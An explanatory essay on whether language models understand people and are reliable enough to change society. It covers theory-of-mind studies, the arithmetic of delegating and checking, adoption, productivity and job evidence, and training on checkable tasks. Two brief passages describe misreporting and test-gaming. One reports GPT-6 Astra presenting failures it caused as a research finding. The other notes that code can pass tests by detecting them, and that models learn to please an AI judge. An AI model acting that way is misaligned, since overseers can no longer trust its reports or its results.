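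In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner then drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice watches the move in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers copied an attention head's output from one version into the other and measured how far the model's answer shifted. Heads in the middle layers indicated whether Alice's belief was out of date. A largely separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the old or new location.

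The researchers then replaced Alice with a photograph taken before or after the truck moves. They also wrote short Python programs that either make a separate copy of a list or only give it a second name, and then change the list. A separate copy keeps the old values, just as Alice keeps her old belief.

Mostly the same attention heads mattered in all three tasks. When the researchers added the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories to the belief stories, it shifted the answers slightly more than the belief stories' own signal did. The signal from the Python programs had 75% of that effect.

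These models apparently treat a false belief as an outdated record, much as Mitchell suggested when she described them as tracking variables. People may do it differently. The right temporoparietal junction, a region of the human brain, responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and many researchers infer that people have specialized mechanisms for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues can't rule out such mechanisms in the models, and they used simple stories with only two possible answers.

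In practical tasks, an AI assistant can often treat a person's knowledge as a stored copy of the facts that may be out of date. To notify everyone who missed a schedule change, for example, it needs to know who saw which version. It needs to know more than this to predict who will be angry about the change.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

A model may correctly state what someone believes but fail to use that belief to predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (2024) tested this with short everyday stories in which someone lacks information. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model might correctly answer that the shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, but still predict that she will put it back. *SimpleToM* found a "jarring gap" between the two abilities in the leading models of 2024.

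Agents also need to choose their own actions in light of what other people know. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test by giving the model Anne's role. The model had to produce particular beliefs in other characters without verbal persuasion. It could only move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers or take them out, and change an object's settings.

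One goal is for the laptop to be in reception and Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room. The model has to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. If it moves the laptop before she leaves, she sees the move and the plan fails. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve beliefs about beliefs, such as what Liam thinks Olivia believes.

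The researchers set 120 goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved a false belief. For each task they also wrote an ordinary story with the same structure and asked the models questions about it. The table shows the results for the false-belief tasks, calculated from the published counts. A model passed the story version only if it answered every question correctly.

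| | Answering questions about a story | Producing the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| People | – | 55% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions best but succeeded at only about a third of the tasks when it had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but its answers did not predict its actions well. It acted successfully in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and in 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong. Anyone choosing a model to work among people would therefore learn little from its score on stories like Sally's.

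The human result comes from 40 people recruited online who had passed two practice tasks. They moved figures around a screen, because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only trial. Each task had only one human attempt, and people who do such work for a living would probably do better. People's success rate also varied less from setting to setting than that of any of the four stronger models.

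The simulated characters were much easier to manage than real colleagues. They went wherever the model sent them and believed only what they saw. They also had no motives, so they didn't question why the model kept sending them out of the room. GPT-5 and the other models in this study are more than a year old, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. But a higher score on these tasks still wouldn't show that a model can handle a suspicious colleague.

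### Why people act

Sally looks in the basket because she believes the marble is there and wants it. The test measures only understanding of her belief, and everyone takes the want for granted. Most research on machines also emphasizes belief. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, found that most of the work focused on false-belief tests.

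Motives are often harder to work out than beliefs. In Lake and colleagues' example, one figure blocks another's way to a box. An observer who knows what both figures believe about the box still can't tell whether the blocking is hostile without knowing what the blocker wants. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that machines need to explain why people act as well as predict what they will do, partly because such explanations could help in rare situations that past observations don't cover.

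The Strange Stories test comes closer to measuring this, because test-takers must explain why a character made a particular remark. De Haan and colleagues gave it to the same models they had tested on the altered stories. All the models got full marks on lies, pretending, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, and GPT-5 also got full marks on sarcasm and double bluffs.

The few mistakes were reasonable. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father walks in and remarks on how clean it is. Claude and Grok 3 mini considered sarcasm but answered that the father hadn't noticed the flour. In another, a clever child playing hide-and-seek chooses the most obvious hiding place. The expected explanation is a double bluff, but some models answered that the place offered better cover, which many people would probably accept.

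Models also do well on tests of emotional intelligence. According to *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, six models averaged 81% on five such tests, while people averaged 56% in the original validation studies.

These results are good evidence that current models know something about human motives. But the test stories are short, and the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. A manager who wants to know why a good employee resigned has to find the relevant facts, and the employee may not be honest about them. A model could explain every Strange Story correctly and still have little idea what to ask that employee.

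### Predicting what people will do

A more direct test is to predict what real people do. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) describes language models as arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available. Models can also reproduce some differences between groups. In an experiment described in the gratitude study, models chose between uncertain rewards in a game while simulating people of different ages. As the simulated age rose from 2 to 20, they tried fewer new options and relied more on those that had already produced rewards, a pattern researchers have also reported in children.

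A model that predicts individuals well can still misrepresent the population. Suppose 70% of a company's customers would accept a price rise and 30% would leave, and a model can't tell who will do which. Its best prediction for each customer is "accept". This is right 70% of the time, but it implies that nobody will leave, so a company relying on it would be unprepared for the loss. If the model instead answers "leave" for a random 30% of customers, it gets the total right but is correct about only 58% of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always gives the most likely answer therefore makes its simulated people too uniform.

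The car-wash question shows how this could happen. More than a quarter of people chose to walk, whereas the newer models that Opper tested all recommended driving. Using the models' answers to represent the public would leave out the people who chose to walk. The models were giving advice, not imitating people, so this isn't a fair test of their ability to simulate a crowd. But it does show that getting better at a puzzle can make a model a worse stand-in for the people who get it wrong.

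Ullman's altered stories pose the same problem. People failed half of them in Strachan and colleagues' experiment, so a model that reasoned perfectly about every character would predict readers' answers poorly. To predict people, a model has to account for where they make mistakes, and Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that people and models often make them in different places.

Expert judgment also seems hard to predict. In Baig and colleagues' test of research proposals, Claude Fable 5 often disagreed with researchers. The test doesn't isolate social understanding, because the model had to judge the proposals themselves. But a company that wants to know how specialists will react needs a model that can judge both the work and the people.

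### Tests made for children

Kosinski argued that if the standard tests are valid, models that pass them have theory of mind, and if the models don't have it, psychologists should stop trusting the tests. Ullman disagrees, arguing that a test can be valid for children but not for machines, because we already know something about how children think. Children learn from far less language than a model does, and we have reason to believe that their minds are built differently. He compares this to a recorded voice that wishes us a nice day. It isn't rude to ignore the recording, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words.

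Sahin and colleagues' experiments make this objection more concrete. De Haan and colleagues cite a rule that a theory-of-mind test is valid only if no easier process could explain success. Tracking outdated photographs and copied lists is arguably such a process, and at least two models seem to rely on it. If children instead use a process specialized for reasoning about minds, the same correct answer about Sally is evidence of one ability in children and another in these models.

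De Haan and colleagues reply that, following Alan Turing, they treat acting as if one has a skill as equivalent to really having it. On this view, how a model reaches its answers matters only if it affects what the model does. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest a practical approach from research on animals and young children, where researchers rule out simpler explanations one at a time and gradually build a case from different kinds of evidence. Kosinski's true-belief stories were a start, but Pang and colleagues want tests of other explanations, such as learned associations.

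Ullman seems right that we can infer less from a machine's passing score than from a child's. A six-year-old who understands Sally's mistake can usually also keep a secret or notice that a friend is upset, so psychologists can learn a good deal from one story. GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on Kosinski's tasks, but its successor GPT-4o got as little as 9% right on stories found by ExploreToM, a program that searches for hard ones. Slater and colleagues built their tasks on the same program without the search, and suggest using the search to find the tasks that are hardest for newer models.

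## Whether large social change requires reliable AI

A model that gets one answer in ten wrong may still be worth using, depending on how long its answers take to check and how much damage an unnoticed error does. So the sceptical argument needs more than evidence of failure. It also needs its third premise, that internet-scale change requires reliability and a grasp of causes. For a single task, simple arithmetic shows when that premise holds.

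### When delegating a task saves time

Suppose a person needs H hours to do a task. If they give it to a model instead, they spend R hours checking the result, and if the result is bad, they throw it away and do the task by hand. If the model succeeds with probability s, the person can expect to spend R + (1 − s) × H hours. This is less than H when

s > R/H

If a task takes four hours by hand and the result takes one hour to check, delegating it to a model saves time as long as the model succeeds more than 25% of the time.

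Now suppose nobody checks, and each failure costs L hours to put right. The expected cost is (1 − s) × L, which is less than H when

s > 1 − H/L

If a failure wastes 400 hours, delegating this four-hour task to the model saves time on average only if the model succeeds more than 99% of the time. The table compares the two ways of delegating the task.

| Success rate | Expected hours with a check | Expected hours without a check |
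|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 | 300 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 200 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 40 |
| 99% | 1.04 | 4.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.004 | 0.4 |

At 99% reliability, delegating a task without checking the result is no better than doing the work by hand, while delegating and checking takes about an hour. Skipping the check becomes the better choice above roughly 99.75%. A person who checks still spends an hour on each task however good the model gets, so they can work at most four times as fast as they would by hand. Only a model that can safely run unchecked removes that limit.

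These formulas assume that the model costs nothing, that asking it takes no time, that a failed result is worthless, and that the check catches every error. The last assumption matters most. If the check misses one error in ten and each missed error wastes 400 hours, the required success rate rises from 25% to 93%.

Relaxing the other assumptions can lower the reliability required. If a person can repair a flawed draft in two hours, checking and repairing take three hours, which is still less than the four needed to do the task by hand, even if the model never produces a finished piece of work. If 2% of a person's own unchecked work also fails, and each failure takes up the same 400 hours, doing the task by hand takes 4 + 0.02 × 400 = 12 hours on average, and an unchecked model has to succeed only 97% of the time.

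None of these formulas includes understanding, so a lack of it matters only if it lowers the success rate or makes errors harder to catch. The labor economist Askitas comes close to this view in *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (2025). He considers language models statistical mirrors that understand nothing, yet he expects them to change white-collar work, institutions and what it means to be an expert. He argues that prediction without causal explanation is good enough for many purposes. He also warns that such systems do well until something breaks with the past, which is when people most need a good prediction. A success rate measured in ordinary months could therefore be much too high for an unusual one.

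### Proofs, tax advice and cars

Unreliable AI can still be useful for mathematical proofs because they are often much easier to check than to find. If a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, often in minutes. Even if a person needs an hour to check each attempt, a model that succeeds more than 0.1% of the time saves work on average when finding the proof by hand would take a thousand hours. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had stood at 246 for more than a decade before the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. OpenAI released the proof with material for verifying it, so others can check the result regardless of how many earlier attempts failed.

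Medical and legal documents are harder cases because the time needed to check them depends on the kind of error. A lawyer can find out in a few minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, but finding a relevant case that the model left out may mean redoing the research, which brings R close to H.

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gives an example in *DAYJOB* (2026), its test of AI agents on tax work. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027, because the owner must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. Checking each sentence of the answer for errors could miss this omission, which could cost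 Anna a lot of money.

Self-driving cars are at the other extreme. A driver who supervises the car has to watch the road for the whole trip, so checking takes as long as driving and R/H is 1. The car saves no time, whatever its success rate. A driverless car has to work without supervision, and its failures can kill people.

Proving that self-driving cars are safe also takes a long time. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. Even if a company's cars killed nobody, they would need to drive about 250 million miles before the company could be 95% confident that they were safer than that average.

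The history of Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, is consistent with this. In October 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. The company opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, nearly nine years after the ride in Austin. By February 2026 it was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week, but in only six metropolitan areas. Waymo's researchers found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

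Waymo reached a very high level of reliability before it offered wide service. It also made the problem easier by keeping its cars within areas it has mapped in detail and by letting them request guidance from a remote employee in confusing situations. Permits and the price of the vehicles also slowed the expansion, so errors caused only part of the delay.

### How one weak step can limit the whole

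The delegation formulas treat each task separately, but most products depend on many tasks. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, models production in which a product is valuable only if every step goes well. The model is named after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. The chance of success is found by multiplying the chances at each step, so ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

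The same arithmetic applies as for an agent's long task, but here different workers and machines do the steps. An unreliable step can therefore be very expensive, even if the step itself is cheap. Suppose ten people make a product worth $100,000, and each does their part correctly 99% of the time. The product succeeds about 90% of the time. If a free model that succeeds 80% of the time replaces one of them, the product succeeds about 73% of the time. The expected loss is about $17,400 per product, so the firm should keep the person unless paying them costs more than that per product. A cheap check right after the model's step would change this conclusion.

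Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applies a related idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). An economy depends on its weak links, so making some tasks almost free helps only until the remaining tasks limit output. Suppose AI can do a third of a firm's work, and the firm needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. If AI did that third instantly and perfectly, and the workers it freed moved to the remaining tasks, the firm could produce at most 1/(2/3) = 1.5 times as much, and greater reliability on the automated third would not raise that limit.

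The weak-link argument is a strong argument against explosive growth, but a much weaker one against change on the scale of the internet. US output per hour grew by about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, up from about 1.5% a year over the previous two decades, and economists credit much of the difference to computers and the internet. An extra 1.5% a year for nine years raises output per hour by about 14%. In the simple model above, AI could match that by taking over only about an eighth of all work, because 1/(7/8) is about 1.14.

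In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability metrics, explain why even useful inventions spread slowly. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products, early adoption, and diffusion through the economy. Electrifying factories, for example, took decades to pay off because owners first had to rebuild them around many small motors instead of one central steam engine. They expect adoption to be even slower where errors are dangerous, as in hospitals. They describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed about two thirds of cases when hospitals tested it.

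Rabanser and colleagues place reliability at the product stage of this scheme, before the human and organizational obstacles. Even with a perfectly reliable agent, offices would therefore still have to reorganize. They suggest that poor reliability, one of several barriers they list, could be part of why agents haven't affected jobs as rapidly as some people predicted.

*AI as Normal Technology* doesn't support the sceptics' conclusion here, though people often cite it as a sceptical work. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They disagree with people who expect AI to transform society suddenly, but they accept that it could change society as much as the internet did over several decades.

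### The internet was unreliable too

The early internet spread even though it was very unreliable. In August 1996 America Online, then the largest US internet provider, went down for 19 hours and cut off about six million customers. Modems dropped calls, pages loaded halfway, and much of what people read online was false.

The internet is a reliable service made from unreliable parts. It breaks each message into packets and doesn't guarantee that any of them will arrive. If the sender gets no confirmation, it sends the packet again. If 5% of packets are lost at random, three attempts to send the same packet will all fail about once in 8,000 times.

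But this works because the sender can tell that a packet is missing. A false birthday looks like a true one, so nothing prompts the user to ask again. The comparison with the internet therefore supports the optimists most where failures are visible, as in software with good tests. It supports them much less in legal research, where nothing shows the user that something was omitted.

Firms can also shift AI to uses where its faults matter less. Rabanser and colleagues point out that tools that assist people can be less reliable because someone reviews the output. They add that perfect consistency would even be a defect in a tool that suggests stories.

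Some workers use AI for jobs they couldn't otherwise have done. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 messages from US ChatGPT users and found that 16.8% of the work-related messages concerned tasks that belong to another occupation. For example, a marketer can try to fix a website without waiting for a developer. Doing this by hand might take the marketer a week, so H is very large and even a low success rate saves time. The marketer can also easily check whether the page loads. If the same marketer asks about a contract, H is just as large, but they may not be able to tell good advice from bad.

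Harmful uses need the least reliability. A scammer who sends a million AI-written emails doesn't care if nearly all of them fail, because failures cost the scammer almost nothing and the victims bear the damage. Ordinary companies can face a milder form of this incentive. If an unchecked failure wastes 400 hours in total but the company loses only 40 of them, its own reliability threshold falls from 99% to 90%. The company may then gain from a system too unreliable for everyone else. AI that isn't reliable enough can therefore still cause social change, and some of that change will be bad.

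### How much paid work models can finish

Two benchmarks compare models directly with professionals, and their results look contradictory. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet, drawn from 44 occupations. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field ranks a model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which.

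According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026), GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are still the most useful scores, since OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra doesn't include a GDPval score.

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including architecture, animation, audio and product design. People compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 met this standard on 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. When the index came out in late 2025, the best score was 2.5%.

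GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional on 85% of GDPval tasks but only 6% of Remote Labor Index projects. The length of the work doesn't seem to explain the gap. GDPval tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and the median Remote Labor Index project takes about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, which helped develop the index. Within the index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer, unlike in METR's software tasks. The type of work matters more. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents, while the freelance projects often require a model to operate design software and judge the result by eye. One project was to redraw a client's engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's attempt looked good at first, but evaluators found flaws in the prongs when they examined it closely.

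GDPval also makes the work easier than it would be in an office. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. However, the Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a draft that a freelancer could finish in an hour.

Even at a success rate of 15.8%, the delegation formula implies that delegating an 11.5-hour project saves time if checking takes less than 1.8 hours. Cost is a bigger obstacle. The median project pays $200, so an attempt is worth about $32 on average, before subtracting the cost of checking. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. Although that is a limit rather than the typical cost, and projects vary widely around the medians, many of these attempts would probably lose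 money.

Checking is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its acceptance rate for older models' work matched that of human evaluators. On GPT-5.5's work, the judge accepted 17.9% of projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every good project, it must also have accepted at least 12% of the bad ones, and nearly two thirds of the work it approved was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't come from its crude 3D model. Someone had to open the 3D file to discover this. If errors cost as much as in the earlier example, most delegation would not be worthwhile with a checker that misses this much.

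In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but every result would have needed revision or rejection. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

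The next generation of models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard for employees.

Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect AI's economic effects to grow as it becomes this reliable at more tasks.

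Social change from AI will probably be gradual if Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are right. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, they collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how well AI did on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found little sign of models suddenly mastering a narrow group of tasks. Instead, performance rose steadily across many kinds of work at once. Because each task has its own costs of checking and failure, steady improvement would make AI reliable enough for different tasks at different times.

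### Adoption compared with the internet

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of working-age American adults had adopted it by August 2025. Three years after reaching the mass market, the internet had an adoption rate of about 30% and the personal computer about 20%.

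OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported that ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025. Comparing the speed of its adoption with the internet's is somewhat unfair, because the internet needed new cables and equipment, while a chatbot needs only the phones and connections that people already have.

Many people can use generative AI without it changing society deeply, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI gives US consumers $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay for it, but most of that value wouldn't appear in statistics on economic output.

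The internet's effects were also small at first. In the last quarter of 1999, more than four years after the network opened fully to commercial traffic, Americans made about 0.6% of their retail purchases online. That figure was a poor guide to how much the internet would later matter to shops.

People who already use AI at work appear to be giving it harder tasks. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) studied how companies use its most capable reasoning models. Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests to these models per active business user grew 3.5-fold, while all requests per user grew only 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). However, the data come from OpenAI's paying customers, who are unlikely to be typical of all firms.

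### Productivity

Measured effects on productivity have been modest. Bick, Blandin and Deming used workers' own estimates of the time they had saved to calculate that generative AI might have raised US labor productivity by up to 1.3% between ChatGPT's release and August 2025. That would be less than half a percent a year, compared with an extra 1.5% a year during the internet boom. But the boom also drew on decades of earlier investment in computers.

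Employers reported even smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

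Workers' estimates of saved time can be badly wrong. In an early 2025 experiment with 16 experienced programmers, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time reviewing and cleaning up the code. In terms of the delegation formula, they had misjudged both R and s.

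This result is now mostly out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the data suggested a speedup, but many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. That made the true effect hard to measure and probably made the estimated speedup too low.

### Jobs

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) studied records from a large US payroll processor. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations and ruled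 out average effects larger than 1%.

Both results could be correct. Danish employers may have reacted differently, and an effect limited to people who have just left college could disappear in an average over all workers. The American decline could also have other causes, such as the rise in interest rates in 2022, although the study compared workers within the same firm to reduce this problem.

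Freelancers have no employment contract to protect them, so the effects of AI should show up among them early. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a study of a large online platform, which found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI got about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less after new AI tools came out in 2022. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit from good news about AI and freelancing, and some freelancers could be getting bigger projects while others get fewer.

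Companies' explanations for layoffs are weaker evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) estimates lost wages from job cuts that companies attributed to AI. A company might cite AI because a model now does the work, because it needs money for AI investments, or because that explanation sounds better to shareholders than falling sales.

On this evidence, generative AI has spread as widely as the internet but has not yet had as deep an effect. Most of the studies of productivity and employment cover models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how the much stronger agents of late 2026 are affecting firms.

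### Errors, cost, law and habit

Nobody has measured how much of the gap between what models can do and what they have changed is due to the models' errors. That share also differs a lot between kinds of work.

For ordinary documents, errors alone seem too small an obstacle to explain why executives were using AI for only an hour and a half a week. If a task takes seven hours by hand and AI's version takes an hour to check, delegating saves time on average as long as AI succeeds more than about 14% of the time. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of GDPval's tasks. Even if messy instructions and missing context cut its success rate to a third of that, the rate would still be well above 14%.

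Whether workers use AI depends largely on habit and management. In Humlum and Vestergaard's data, 47% of Danish workers in exposed occupations used chatbots when their employer didn't encourage it, compared with 83% when their employer did. Encouragement may not explain the whole difference, since employers who are keen on AI may also hire workers who are. But the models make the same errors in both groups of firms, so differences in reliability don't explain the gap.

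OpenAI's usage study also suggests that ability is only part of the explanation. Departments where a new model had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of the best models faster, but the correlation was only 0.34, which would account for about 12% of the differences between departments. With 19 departments, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance, so the study is weak evidence for 12% or any other share.

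Cost matters most for the best models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Price may soon be less of an obstacle, since the price of a given level of ability has been falling fast, but checking the output takes human time, and the cost of that is not falling at the same rate.

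Laws can require human involvement even when a model performs well. In most places, only a licensed lawyer may represent a client and only a licensed professional may prescribe most drugs. Rabanser and colleagues cite legal services as a case where such obstacles are serious. Cheaper drafting may not make a lawsuit cheaper if both sides respond by producing more documents for each other and the judge to read.

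Errors explain much more about the freelance projects, where even Fable 5 fails more than four times out of five, and about any work that has to run without supervision. But the kind of error has changed. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and are harder to describe. He also points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of the experiment is a good example of the newer kind of mistake. Noticing it takes an experienced colleague, so it adds more to the work of checking than a wrong date would.

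These causes are also hard to separate, since many rules and habits exist because of errors. For example, a hospital might require a doctor to sign every AI-written summary because summaries can be wrong. If errors became rare enough, the hospital might drop the requirement. Waymo's experience suggests that this takes years of evidence from real use, which a hospital can collect only by using the system while doctors still check it.

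## Whether current methods can close the gaps

Sceptics argue that generative AI needs large improvements before it can change society as much as the internet did. How serious an obstacle this is depends on the kind of improvement needed. If developers only have to train the same kind of model further, routine work may produce the improvement within a year or two. Better tools and checks around the model could come even sooner. The obstacle is serious if developers have to replace today's models with a different kind of system that nobody yet knows how to build.

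Small changes sometimes produce large gains. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model's score tripled when engineers switched on two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

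### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Predicting words teaches a model to write like its training text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 partly this way, on maths problems with known answers and programming problems with tests.

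In a common version of the method, the credit for each attempt is

credit = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts at the problem

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and solves it twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives each success a credit of 0.75 and each failure a credit of −0.25. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

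Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can find methods that aren't in its training text. It can also learn useful habits, such as checking a result a second way, because attempts that include them succeed more often.

All this depends on a check that is fast, cheap and hard to game. A computer running a one-minute set of software tests nonstop produces more than half a million results a year. A business plan may take two years to produce one, and that result may be mostly luck. If one kind of plan works 60% of the time and another 40%, a researcher would need to try each about 95 times to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

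Developers can use human raters or another AI model to judge work that no program can check, but the model being trained then learns to produce what the judge approves, whether or not it is good. Nearly two thirds of the work approved by the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects was unacceptable, so a model trained on its verdicts would get credit for bad work more often than for good work. Code can also pass a programming test without solving the problem, for instance by detecting the test and returning the expected number, but engineers can fix a bad test much more easily than they can define a good business plan.

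### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics in autumn 2026 shows how far models can get when checks are this good. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics, tightly limits how much the number of primes up to any given size can differ from a simple estimate.

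Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and proves exactly the statement that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Several independent proof checkers also accepted the proof.

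*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how the work was divided. Alpöge chose the line of attack, combining two ideas from a simplified setting, and found the right place to apply them. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument links many copies of a construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested a chain √X links long for a sum running up to X. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

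Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but doubts that it will carry over to much else. He points out that Alpöge guided the work for months, and that he and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines that people had spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing like this. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which he describes as brute force that didn't generalize.

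Marcus is right that this proof needed an expert, but other recent results needed much less help. In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

The comparison with Deep Blue seems wrong, though. A chess program can list every legal move and look ahead from each one, but there are too many possible proofs of even a hundred lines to list. A proof checker only accepts or rejects what it is given, so something has to propose ideas worth checking, and here Claude proposed many of them. This makes it hard to maintain that such models can only repeat or reshuffle what they have read.

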